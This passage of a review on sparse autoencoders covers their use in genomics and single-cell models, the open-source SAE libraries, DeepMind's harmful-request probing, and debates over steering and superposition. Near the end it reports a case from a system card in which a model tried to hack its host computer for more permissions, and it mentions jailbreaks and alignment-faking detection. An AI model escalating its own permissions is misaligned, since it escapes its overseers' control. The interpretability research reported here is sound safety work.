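Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the feature as a prophage detector on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was cleanly active on the prophages, but in others it was noisy throughout or active in unrelated places. After they smoothed the signal and grouped it into regions, the feature had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A small neural network trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples scored 0.680, and ProkBERT-mini, a DNA model more than 60 times smaller than Evo 2, scored 0.658.

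The prophage feature did well for a single direction trained only to reconstruct activations. But geNomad, a standard tool that relies on known phage genes, scored higher, at about 0.79. Brixi and colleagues had also used geNomad's labels to find the feature, so a biologist who wants to locate prophages would do better to run geNomad.

### Filtering structural variants

*A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) compared SAE features with ordinary classifiers as ways to filter out falsely reported structural variants. A structural variant is a large difference between a person's genome and the standard reference genome, in this case an insertion or deletion of at least 50 bases. Software finds these variants by comparing sequenced fragments of a person's DNA with the reference, but some of the variants it reports are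 false. The data were 50,795 reported variants from two well-studied genomes, 5,953 of them false.

Researchers trained 31 TopK SAEs on layer 26 of Evo 2, with 2,048 to 32,768 features and $k$ from 4 to 128. They chose one with $k = 64$ and 4,096 features, no more than the number of dimensions in the activation. They rejected calls that activated too many of its features linked to false calls, and also trained a neural network on the features.

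| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No extra filter | 93.8% |
| Rejecting calls by their SAE features | 91.1% |
| Best neural network on SAE features | 92.4% |
| Random forest on 15 standard measurements | 95.7% |
| Best image-based network | 95.9% |

The SAE filters did worse than accepting every call. They were tested on only part of the data, but by the published counts, accepting every call in that part would still score about 93.5%. Combining several kinds of model did not beat the random forest either.

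The likely reason is that Kalra and colleagues gave Evo 2 the 1,000 bases around each variant from the reference genome, not the person's own reads. The random forest's most informative measurement was the number of reads that supported the call, which Evo 2 did not receive. If software makes a correct call in one person and a false call at the same place in another, the SAE receives identical input for both. The study is therefore better evidence about what DNA sequence alone can contribute to this task than about SAEs.

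The features did describe the variants. One was active on deletions of Alu elements, sequences of about 300 bases with copies throughout the human genome. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped a known Alu element. Another was active almost only on the X chromosome, and a third only on false calls, so it may mark a technical error. Kalra and colleagues think such features could suggest new measurements for simpler classifiers. They have not shown this, and genome databases already list Alu elements.

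### Cells as lists of genes

Single-cell models are trained on counts of the RNA copies of each gene in a cell, which indicate how active the gene is. In Geneformer and scGPT, two of the best-known, each token is a gene and the input for one cell is a list of its genes. An SAE on these models therefore produces a list of features for each gene in each cell. Geneformer orders the genes by how active each one is compared with its typical level across the training data, and uses only the order. scGPT receives the genes along with their measured amounts.

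Earlier dictionaries for Geneformer and scGPT had features that matched groups of genes known to work together, for instance because their proteins interact or belong to the same biochemical pathway. Kendiukhov (2026) studied how the features affect one another in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*. His TopK SAEs had 4,608 features for Geneformer and 2,048 for scGPT, with 32 active at a time.

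He set one feature to zero at an early layer, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how every feature in the later layers changed. He repeated this for 200 cells and divided the average change $\bar{\Delta}$ by its standard deviation across cells:

$$d = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

If removing a feature lowers a later one by 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, then $d$ is −1.5. He linked two features if $d$ was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change went in the same direction in more than 70% of the cells. He found 96,892 links on a single laptop, using up to 120 starting features in each of four set-ups.

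In every set-up, most links were negative, meaning that removing the first feature weakened the second. Kendiukhov calls this "inhibitory dominance," but a negative link means the first feature normally supports the second.

Between 51% and 69% of the links joined features that shared a biological annotation, compared with 9% to 23% expected by chance. But Kendiukhov had chosen starting features that were well annotated. When he instead drew 20 annotated features at random, the share fell to 21.5% in one draw and 26.3% in another, at least 2.5 times the chance rate.

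The feature annotations need careful interpretation. In K562, a cell line from a leukaemia patient, the feature with the most downstream links is labelled "nervous system development." The label is based on the known functions of the genes that activate the feature most, and a gene can have many functions.

Kendiukhov also tested whether the links match how genes regulate one another in real cells. In laboratory experiments that turned down one gene at a time, the links predicted whether other genes would rise or fall barely better than a baseline that ignores which genes are involved, by 0.03 percentage points in K562 cells and 0.35 in a non-cancerous line. The size of a link had almost no relation to the size of the real effect. The links agreed better with laboratory maps of where transcription factors bind, which contained the predicted pairs about twice as often as expected by chance.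 The circuits therefore describe how the models compute, but they are at most a weak guide to how genes control one another.

### Why Goodfire used a probe

Goodfire returned to Evo 2 in 2026, working with the Mayo Clinic to predict which genetic variants cause disease. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a supervised probe that compares Evo 2's activations for the normal and altered sequences. Its labels came from ClinVar, a public database of human variants. The probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.997 on 839,000 single-base changes, meaning it had a 99.7% chance of ranking a randomly chosen harmful variant above a randomly chosen harmless one. It scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data.

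To explain predictions, Goodfire trained further probes to recognise known elements such as regulatory regions and the sites where cells cut out introns. The software measures how much a variant changes each of these probes' outputs, and a language model turns the results into a written explanation. Another language model rated explanations for 154 well-studied variants at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from basic information about the variant alone. Goodfire presents all the explanations as hypotheses for experts to check.

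Goodfire already had an SAE for Evo 2 and could have built the explanations from its features. The announcement compares the probe with other variant predictors but not with SAE features, so the choice of a probe reflects the company's judgement rather than a measured result. That judgement is understandable because ClinVar has hundreds of thousands of labelled variants, and a probe can combine everything in the activation to fit those labels, whereas an SAE learns its features without them. Brixi and colleagues made a similar choice in 2025 when they trained a supervised classifier on layer 26, the same layer as the SAE, to predict exons accurately.

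This also weakens the case for the concept-first search as a practical tool, because anyone who has the annotations can train a probe instead. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches for prophages, and the trained classifier performed slightly better. The search still shows which known concepts a dictionary contains, which helps researchers judge whether its unnamed features are worth studying.

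Goodfire withdrew its SAE product for language models but still sees a role for SAEs in genomics. Its probes can only detect mechanisms that someone has already labelled, and it suggests that SAEs could find functional features that have no name yet. The closest examples so far are three places where the prophage feature was active although geNomad had found no phage. They contained genes typical of prophages, such as those for enzymes that insert DNA into a genome.

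Lindsey and colleagues' results suggest that phage candidates flagged by models need careful checking. They reviewed by hand 305 regions that at least two models had flagged as phage DNA but that the reference data did not list. They judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the remaining 191 had only weak signs of phage DNA or were other kinds of mobile DNA, which can look much like a prophage.

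## The software that carried the method between fields

The same training code can serve models of text, images, proteins or shop purchases because an SAE receives only a model's activations, which are lists of numbers whatever kind of model produced them. The example code in *SAELens*, Decode Research's library for training and studying SAEs, loads an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B and feeds it random vectors of 2,304 numbers, the length of that model's activations. The code runs normally, although the features it returns mean nothing. Researchers in a new field therefore have to supply activations from a model they care about and a way to judge the features, while libraries can do most of the rest.

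### The shared pipeline

Training a sparse autoencoder starts with choosing a model, a layer and a dataset, then recording the activations, which can take a lot of storage. In an example from the guide to *saev*, a library for vision transformers, 1.2 million images produce about 240 million activations at one layer, and these fill 723 GB of disk.

Language researchers often use more data than that. In *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (2023), Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller describe SAEs trained on about 800 million tokens. At four bytes per number, their 512-number activations would have taken about 1.6 terabytes, more than they had room for. They instead kept a buffer of activations from a few thousand passages, drew from it at random until it was half empty, and refilled it from new passages. The random order matters because neighbouring tokens come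 from the same passage, so a batch of them would be a poor sample of the data. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* computes activations during training instead of storing them on disk. This allows very large models and datasets, but the activations have to be recomputed every time a researcher tries new settings.

During training, the code repeatedly takes a batch, computes the loss and adjusts the weights. Some features "die" early on, meaning they stop responding to any input. Marks and Mueller found that too many died in the first few steps, and fixed this by gradually raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) from a low value. Like Bricken and colleagues, they also periodically gave dead features new weights. Other libraries send dead features an artificial training signal, called ghost gradients, or use the extra loss term from Gao and colleagues.

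Afterwards, the library computes scores such as L0 and loss recovered, and collects the examples that activate each feature most strongly. For images, *saev* finds the 128 patches where a feature is strongest, saves the images that contain them, and colours each image by the feature's strength.

The middle of this pipeline transfers almost unchanged, while the steps at either end need the most new work:

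| Step | Language models | What other fields changed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | One per token of text | One per image patch, amino acid, DNA base or gene |
| Shuffle | Mix tokens from many passages | Nothing essential |
| Train | Reconstruction error plus a sparsity rule | Dictionary size, sparsity level and sometimes the scaling of activations |
| Revive dead features | New weights, ghost gradients or an extra loss term | Nothing essential |
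| Score | Loss on predicting the next token | Image similarity, expert annotations or the model's own task |
| Display | Passages with highlighted tokens | Highlighted patches, protein structures or genome maps |

Scoring is the most important of these changes. A library can calculate variance explained for any model, but it can't determine whether a feature matches a binding site, so Simon and Zou had to build a comparison with Swiss-Prot.

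### The main libraries

The first widely shared libraries came from language-model researchers. Marks and Mueller released *dictionary_learning* by December 2023. The earliest SAELens release listed on the *sae-lens* page of piwheels, an archive of Python packages, is version 0.1.0, dated 6 April 2024. EleutherAI released *sparsify* (2024) in May, and OpenAI released *Sparse autoencoders* (2024) in June.

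The vision toolkits include *saev*, from Ohio State University's NLP Group, and *Overcomplete*, which Harvard's Kempner Institute helped fund. *Overcomplete* directs vision researchers to a third, Prisma, which records activations from vision transformers and trains SAEs on them.

| Library | Makers | Start | Built for | Sparsity methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dictionary_learning | Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller, later also Adam Karvonen | By December 2023 | Language models | L1 at first, later TopK and others |
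| SAELens | Joseph Bloom, later Decode Research | April 2024 | Language models | L1 in the first release |
| sparsify | EleutherAI | May 2024 | Language models from the sharing site Hugging Face | TopK |
| OpenAI's code | OpenAI | June 2024 | GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model | TopK |
| Overcomplete | Researchers supported by the Kempner Institute | In use by early 2025 | Large vision models | L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU |
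| saev | Samuel Stevens, Ohio State University | Early 2025 | Vision transformers | L1 |

Licences were not much of an obstacle. SAELens, dictionary_learning, sparsify and OpenAI's code all have the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The *saev* repository also displays an MIT badge, but the citation Stevens (2025) supplies for it lists a Creative Commons licence, a type more common for documents.

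The libraries differ in how actively their makers maintain them. Bloom and his collaborators published more than 100 versions of SAELens in its first 15 months. As of March 2025, OpenAI had not changed its repository since July 2024, five weeks after creating it. OpenAI's code is therefore mainly a reference for how Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs, while SAELens is a tool others can build on.

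SAELens's current documentation still lists the three aims given in its first release, *SAE Lens*: training SAEs, analysing them, and producing insights that make it easier to create safe and aligned AI systems. OSU NLP Group's *saev* descends from Bloom's code, but the group describes it simply as a package for training SAEs on vision transformers and looking through their features.

### Public feature browsers

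Many researchers first saw SAE features on a web page. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* with a browser for all the features of their one-layer model, and Gao and colleagues released a similar viewer for their SAEs on open models. Callum McDougall wrote an open-source version of Anthropic's interface. Bloom included a version of it in SAE Lens, so anyone who trained an SAE with that library could produce a similar page.

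Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, now collects many dictionaries. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) added an interface there for comparing scores across hundreds of open SAEs.

These tools display text, so other fields had to build their own. Fry's app shows images, Stevens and colleagues' tool lets users select image patches and edit features, and the Arc Institute's viewer displays features along bacterial genomes. A feature browser lets readers examine features left out of the paper without training an SAE or renting a graphics processor.

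### Who used whose code

The clearest path the code took between fields was from language models to vision. OSU NLP Group states that *saev* began as a fork (a separately developed copy) of Hugo Fry's code, which was itself a fork of Bloom's. Fry used his version for the April 2024 CLIP features, and Stevens and colleagues used *saev* to compare CLIP with DINOv2.

Pach and colleagues state that *sae for vlm*, their code for the Monosemanticity Score experiments and for steering LLaVA, uses the SAE implementation from dictionary_learning. Other language researchers forked the same library to train crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models, such as Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training.

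A third group of vision papers, including *Archetypal SAE* and *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, used the *Overcomplete* library. Its developers describe it as a toolbox for experimenting with dictionary learning on vision models, and recommend sparsify, OpenAI's code and SAELens for work on language models. The library also includes older methods such as non-negative matrix factorisation, which can add dictionary entries together but not subtract them. Fel and colleagues had studied these methods in vision before the modern SAE papers appeared, so the library added SAEs to an existing line of research.

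Researchers also carried the method between fields. The forum post *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* is by a researcher who spent a summer studying vision SAEs at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, then joined Meta's video-generation team as a visiting researcher. According to the *saev* guide, Fry is also an author of a paper that uses SAEs to write radiology reports.

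### Libraries, simplicity and famous results

These records show that some vision researchers copied or installed code written for language models. It is harder to tell whether libraries drove the spread, because the same researchers might have written their own code without them.

An SAE is simple enough to rewrite. It consists of two matrices, two offset vectors and a sparsity rule, and the complete source package for the first release of *saev* is a 33-kilobyte download. The number of libraries also suggests that rewriting is easy. At least six groups published their own within about a year and a half, often with overlapping functions. AI Safety Foundation's *sparse_autoencoder*, whose defaults follow *Towards Monosemanticity*, is another. The sparse autoencoder in Fel and colleagues' 2023 vision framework predates all of these libraries.

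Training an SAE is harder than writing down its equations. Bloom wrote that training is hard for a number of reasons, and that his library would create value mainly by making it possible for people with little expertise. A library saves newcomers from having to rediscover fixes such as raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Marks and Mueller gave the effort of training as one reason to share trained dictionaries. They had wanted to work on an application themselves but had found no dictionaries to use.

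The third explanation is that famous results created the demand, and the software made those results easier to repeat. The libraries' histories support this, since each library followed published work. Marks and Mueller used the recipe in *Towards Monosemanticity*, with a buffer modelled on the replication by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. They released their code because more people were already starting dictionary-learning projects. EleutherAI roughly follows Gao and colleagues in sparsify and does not plan to support the L1 penalty, which it considers worse than TopK. Stevens and colleagues used the L1 SAE and the activation scaling from Anthropic's papers.

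The main papers and libraries appeared within months of each other, so timing doesn't show which of them spread the method. Two groups that use the same recipe may also have read the same paper instead of sharing code. For example, Simon and Zou's L1 penalty and Goodfire's BatchTopK SAE for Evo 2 both match methods that language researchers had published, but that doesn't show whose software either group used. The documented forks are mostly in vision, so the case for libraries is strongest there. Most likely, famous results persuaded people to try SAEs, while libraries reduced the effort and influenced the settings they used.

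### Settings copied from language models

The influence of libraries is easiest to see in the settings. For GPT-2 small, Bloom suggested a learning rate of 0.0004 and an L1 weight $\lambda$ of 0.00008, and his example used a dictionary with 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. Fry used all three values for CLIP, although Bloom had warned that the right learning rate and L1 weight would vary for other models.

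Most of Fry's features were active very rarely, on images with no obvious common subject. He suspected that the dictionary was too large, but one a quarter of the size gave very similar results. He thought the data was another likely cause, because ImageNet covers a narrow range of subjects (118 of its 1,000 classes are dogs). The average number of active features (L0) was only 26, but one image activated 6,458 of the 16,384 features in the smaller dictionary. An average L0 that would be normal for a language model can therefore hide serious problems with a dictionary.

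The L1 weight is especially hard to transfer because its effect depends on the size of the activations. If every activation and feature strength becomes $c$ times larger, the loss becomes

$$c^2\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda c \sum_i f_i = c^2\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c} \sum_i f_i\right)$$

The same $\lambda$ is then $c$ times weaker relative to the reconstruction error. In the earlier example, $\lambda = 0.2$ reduced a feature's strength from 2 to 1.9, or 5%. With an activation ten times larger, the strength would fall from 20 to 19.9, or 0.5%.

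Marks and Mueller trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on each of the six layers of a small language model, using the same L1 weight for all of them. The average number of active features (L0) rose from 10 in the first layer to 235 in the last. They suggested this happened because activations grow larger in later layers, and because their method of reviving dead features might have produced too many features that are active most of the time. With a larger dictionary and three times the L1 weight, L0 fell to between 3 and 44, but at most 23% of the features in any layer were alive.

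Rescaling the activations makes a setting such as the L1 weight easier to reuse. Templeton and colleagues multiply all activations by one number so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. The *saev* code includes this step, but its guide recommends turning it off because the implementation has a bug. Users who turn it off can't rely on an L1 weight from a paper that rescaled its activations.

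TopK avoids this problem because multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change which features are largest. Users still have to choose $k$. EleutherAI's example for Meta's Llama 3 8B language model uses 192 active features per token, while the example in *Overcomplete* uses 10 per activation. Neither number comes from a theory of how many concepts a token or an image patch should contain.

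Libraries usually set dictionary size as a multiple of the activation's length. The multiple is 16 in the example for dictionary_learning, 32 in EleutherAI's SAEs for Llama 3, and 64 in Bloom's example. This ties the number of features to the width of the model, but the number of concepts worth finding also depends on the data. In Pach and colleagues' experiments on CLIP, scores across the whole dictionary peaked when the dictionary was four times the width of the layer. Kalra and colleagues chose a dictionary no larger than the activation when they filtered structural variants.

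Sometimes the scaling itself has to change, as it did for FLUX.1, where nearly all of Shabalin and colleagues' features were dead at first. A failure that severe is easy to notice, but a dictionary with somewhat too many features, or a penalty that is somewhat too weak, can still produce convincing top-activating examples. A newcomer who relies on those examples may never find out that the settings were wrong.

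## Why safety researchers lowered their expectations, 2025 to 2026

While biologists were publishing their first dictionaries, some of the researchers who had promoted SAEs for language models were losing confidence in them. In 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In March 2025 the team announced that it would put less effort into SAE research.

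Protein researchers could compare their features with Swiss-Prot, but there is no such list of a language model's true concepts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote DeepMind's announcement, therefore looked for a task on which they could measure success without reference to interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as catching a model that only pretends to share its makers' aims, SAEs should already make something possible that simpler tools do not.

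### Detecting harmful requests

The chosen task was to detect, from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. The label depends on what the user wants, not on whether the model refuses, so a request still counts as harmful when a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model into complying) succeeds.

The team expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar data. A linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features would have to rely on concepts such as danger or violence, which should still apply when the wording changes.

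The harmful training examples came from the HarmBench dataset and the harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking texts harmless by adding an instruction, such as to report only the text's word count. The unfamiliar test data came from other datasets, including one of requests that sound toxic but are not, and used jailbreaks and instructions absent from training. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the unfamiliar set.

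The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat version of the model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, with no real replies from the model. The team suspected these SAEs had missed concepts specific to conversations, so it also trained them further on actual chats.

The researchers measured results with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, to see how much useful information the SAE loses:

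| | Training data | Similar held-out data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss from using the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss from using the further-trained SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The best single SAE feature did worse than the linear probe, though it came close in some cases after the extra training. With five or more features, SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data, where the linear probe held up. The team had predicted the opposite.

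The reconstruction results help explain the gap. A linear probe on the reconstruction can use every feature, so its drop in performance comes from information the SAE discarded, not from a limit on the number of features. Almost all of the drop occurs on unfamiliar data, where SAEs were supposed to have the advantage.

However, the linear probe scored 0.999, so the SAE could at best have matched it. The task could therefore provide evidence against SAEs but hardly any in their favour. The team was surprised that the probe did so well on what had seemed a complex task.

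SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. Among the features that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, one seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that the harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They removed this and other formatting differences from the data. Because this helped the linear probe as well as the SAE probes, the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed. The team doubted that it would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, but thought it could plausibly have found the flaws without SAEs, given more time.

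### What DeepMind concluded

The team concluded that its SAEs had not found the concepts needed to be useful on an important task, while a linear probe could find a useful direction. It was unsure why. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE may be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts. Or Gemma may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it. The team had also become less sure of its starting assumption that an ideal SAE should generalise better than a linear probe.

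The team wrote that the probing results were disheartening but would not have changed their plans on their own. Other groups had reported failures with unlearning and steering, and the successes mostly involved narrow tasks. In one, removing SAE features stopped a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) better than other methods when labelled data was scarce. But regular expressions are a simple concept that is probably easy for an SAE to capture. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they outperform other methods.

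The researchers therefore thought SAEs were unlikely to be a game changer soon and plausibly never would be, and they speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in them. They still expected SAEs to help in debugging mysterious behaviour, and listed unlearning in image generators, auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about labelled text as promising uses. They did not call SAEs useless, tell others to stop working on them or commit to giving them up. They advised spending less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out what goes wrong and whether dictionaries that need less compute would be good enough.

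### Sparse probing on 113 tasks

DeepMind's experiment covered one concept, for which labels were plentiful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied much the same question in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence logically follows from another. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so they are not fully independent.

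The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text, mainly from Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For the SAE probe, they picked the $k$ features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a linear classifier to those features alone. They used $k = 16$ to make probes easy to interpret and $k = 128$ to make them more accurate. As baselines, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations, including a linear classifier and a small neural network.

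With so many SAEs and tasks, some SAE probe will beat the other methods somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved this person's results on new data. Including them can even make results worse. If a linear probe scored 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on new data, while an SAE probe scored 0.91 and 0.87, the practitioner would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on new data.

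With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected SAEs to help more in harder conditions, so they tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets with as few as 5% or as many as 95% positive examples, and sets with up to half the labels flipped. In the flipped-label tests, they compared one SAE probe directly with a linear probe because they couldn't use corrupted validation data to choose between probes. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

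Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the probes on altered text, such as translations or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Linear probes did better than SAE probes across eight such tests. To find out why, the researchers had a language model rank the top eight features by the relevance of their descriptions in three tasks where the SAE probe had failed badly. For spotting the phrase "living room", the model ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for laboratory materials last. Dropping the less relevant features improved two of the three probes, by 0.024 and 0.052. The third probe, which recognised politicians among historical figures, seemed to need all eight.

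They also tested SAEs for finding flaws in data, the use DeepMind had found most valuable. One SAE feature predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the official labels of a standard dataset, because many of those labels are wrong. But simple methods could also reveal these flaws, such as running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages where it responds most strongly.

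Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse when they used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. DeepMind found little benefit from using the highest strength, perhaps because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it can help but does not consistently beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that linear probes also did better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

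### Steering and unlearning

The other widely cited failure was in steering. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark for controlling language models, with the subtitle "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". One baseline was stating the desired behaviour in the prompt. In earlier work on unlearning, Farrell and colleagues tried to remove knowledge about bioweapons by holding related SAE features at fixed values, and found this less effective than existing methods.

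*Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* (2026), a reply to AxBench, disputes the steering result. An adviser of two AxBench researchers then wrote *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a song that mocks both camps. The two papers' titles do not quite contradict each other, since SAEs can beat a baseline under some conditions and lose to it in general. Someone choosing a steering method needs to know how often SAEs do better and how much effort it takes to find the right feature.

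### What a failed probe shows

The DeepMind announcement led to an argument over whether the team had tested the right thing. Tom McGrath of Goodfire was puzzled by the shift away from SAE research. He valued the general approach more than SAEs in particular, because he considered unsupervised learning "the only way to actually learn something new." Nanda replied that researchers had hoped SAEs would find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and break a model down completely. He still thought SAEs were promising for the first purpose, and said that the team had tested the other two.

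Samuel Marks, who had released the dictionary_learning library with Aaron Mueller, disagreed. He argued that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into concepts people understand, with nothing missing, probes on a few of its features might generalise no better than ordinary probes. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, so the failure was more informative about interpretability in general than about SAEs.

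Nanda answered that he had changed his mind because of more than the probing results. He also cited the failure of several practical uses and known defects in SAEs, such as missing concepts and features that stay inactive on text that fits their description. He would have accepted SAE probes that performed nearly as well as linear probes, but a clear gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because the concept doesn't exist in the model or because the SAE is poor.

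The disagreement is partly about which jobs need an SAE. A linear probe is the obvious choice when there are thousands of labelled harmful requests to train it on. Marks is more interested in cases where people know the concept but have no data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that guesses someone's profession from a short biography may rely on gender if most of the nurses in its training data are women. The usual remedy is to collect biographies in which gender doesn't predict profession, but these may not be available. Marks and his colleagues instead had a person read the descriptions of the SAE features that the classifier used and switch off those about gender, a method that needs no new labels.

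A simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later worked well on that dataset too. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, and said this made him less confident that the original method would work on harder cases. He still thought that interpretability had a chance of solving the underlying problem and that almost nothing else did. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up in practice, since anyone willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put the same work into creating the missing data.

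The two sides agreed more on what an SAE is. Another member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs with clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels, and no longer expected them to reveal the directions a model truly uses. Marks said he had always treated them as fancy clustering, loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. He accepted that people who had hoped for enumerative safety, a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, had good reason to be disappointed. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated.

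### How the labs changed course

DeepMind's team had described in its announcement a "pragmatic approach" to SAEs, in which a rougher tool that needs fewer resources may be good enough, instead of a search for the model's true units. By late 2025 it was calling all its interpretability research "pragmatic". But it also released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, so it had changed what it expected from SAEs without abandoning them entirely.

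Goodfire had more at stake because it sold access to features. In December 2024 it launched Ember, which Contrary Research describes as a hosted service that lets customers adjust a model's behaviour through its features. Goodfire had trained the SAEs on activations from Llama 3.3 70B. It withdrew its SAE demo and API in February 2026. The next month, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), McGrath and Dan Balsam, also of Goodfire, explained a shift from SAEs to the geometric structure of activations.

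That shift came from the idea that a concept may have a richer shape than a feature, which is a single direction. The days of the week, for example, could lie around a circle. An SAE might cover the circle with separate features without showing that they are related. Goodfire researchers published a paper in May 2026 on whether SAEs can capture such geometry, and another on steering models along curved surfaces instead of straight lines.

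Anthropic continued to use SAEs to examine new models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes one case from the 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. In episodes where the model tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions, Anthropic's researchers found active features for security risks, unsafe code and persisting after failure. Switching off the first two made the model more aggressive. Apparently the model had been using those features to recognise that it should stop, rather than being driven by them to hack.

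This result is useful because the features gave the researchers something to test, and the test corrected a natural assumption. It also shows that people can predict little about the effect of an edit from a feature's name. The same researchers used a linear probe to study whether the model recognised that it was in a test, a concept they could specify in advance.

Anthropic has also developed methods that could replace SAEs for some tasks. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in English. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, combine this with the SAE's training objective. One network turns an activation into text, and training rewards text from which the activation can be recovered. This method produces descriptions directly, whereas an SAE produces numbered features that people must then name.

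A verbalizer's descriptions are somewhat less reliable than SAE features. Astral Codex Ten points out that a verbalizer is itself a black box and tends to guess when it lacks the information. It may also miss kinds of misbehaviour unlike those in its training. An SAE feature has a fixed direction, so a researcher can collect every passage on which it is active and check whether its name fits.

### The challenge to superposition

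None of this removed the original reason for SAEs. If networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, researchers need some way to separate them, even if SAEs do it badly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire denied that networks generally pack concepts this way. He had helped write some of the papers that made the case for superposition, and in 2023 he had started OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence and that they can study a network's own neurons without training a second model to untangle them.

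Cammarata starts with the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts. After years of seeing its images, he asked what they might have in common and decided that the neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata also went back to a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to scatter its signal across unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car there, something later in the network should read that combination. He now says that nothing does, and that he knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

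Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, which Cammarata blames on the network's architecture. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small networks one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in large ones separate neurons covered specific cars. The superposition hypothesis predicts instead that a network short of space will combine unrelated things.

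He attributes most of the remaining oddities in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. His example is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

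His headline figures come from early audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The older figure for comparison comes from GPT-2 XL, in which a method like the one in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* could make sense of few neurons. Hindustan Times reports a newer count for the same model:

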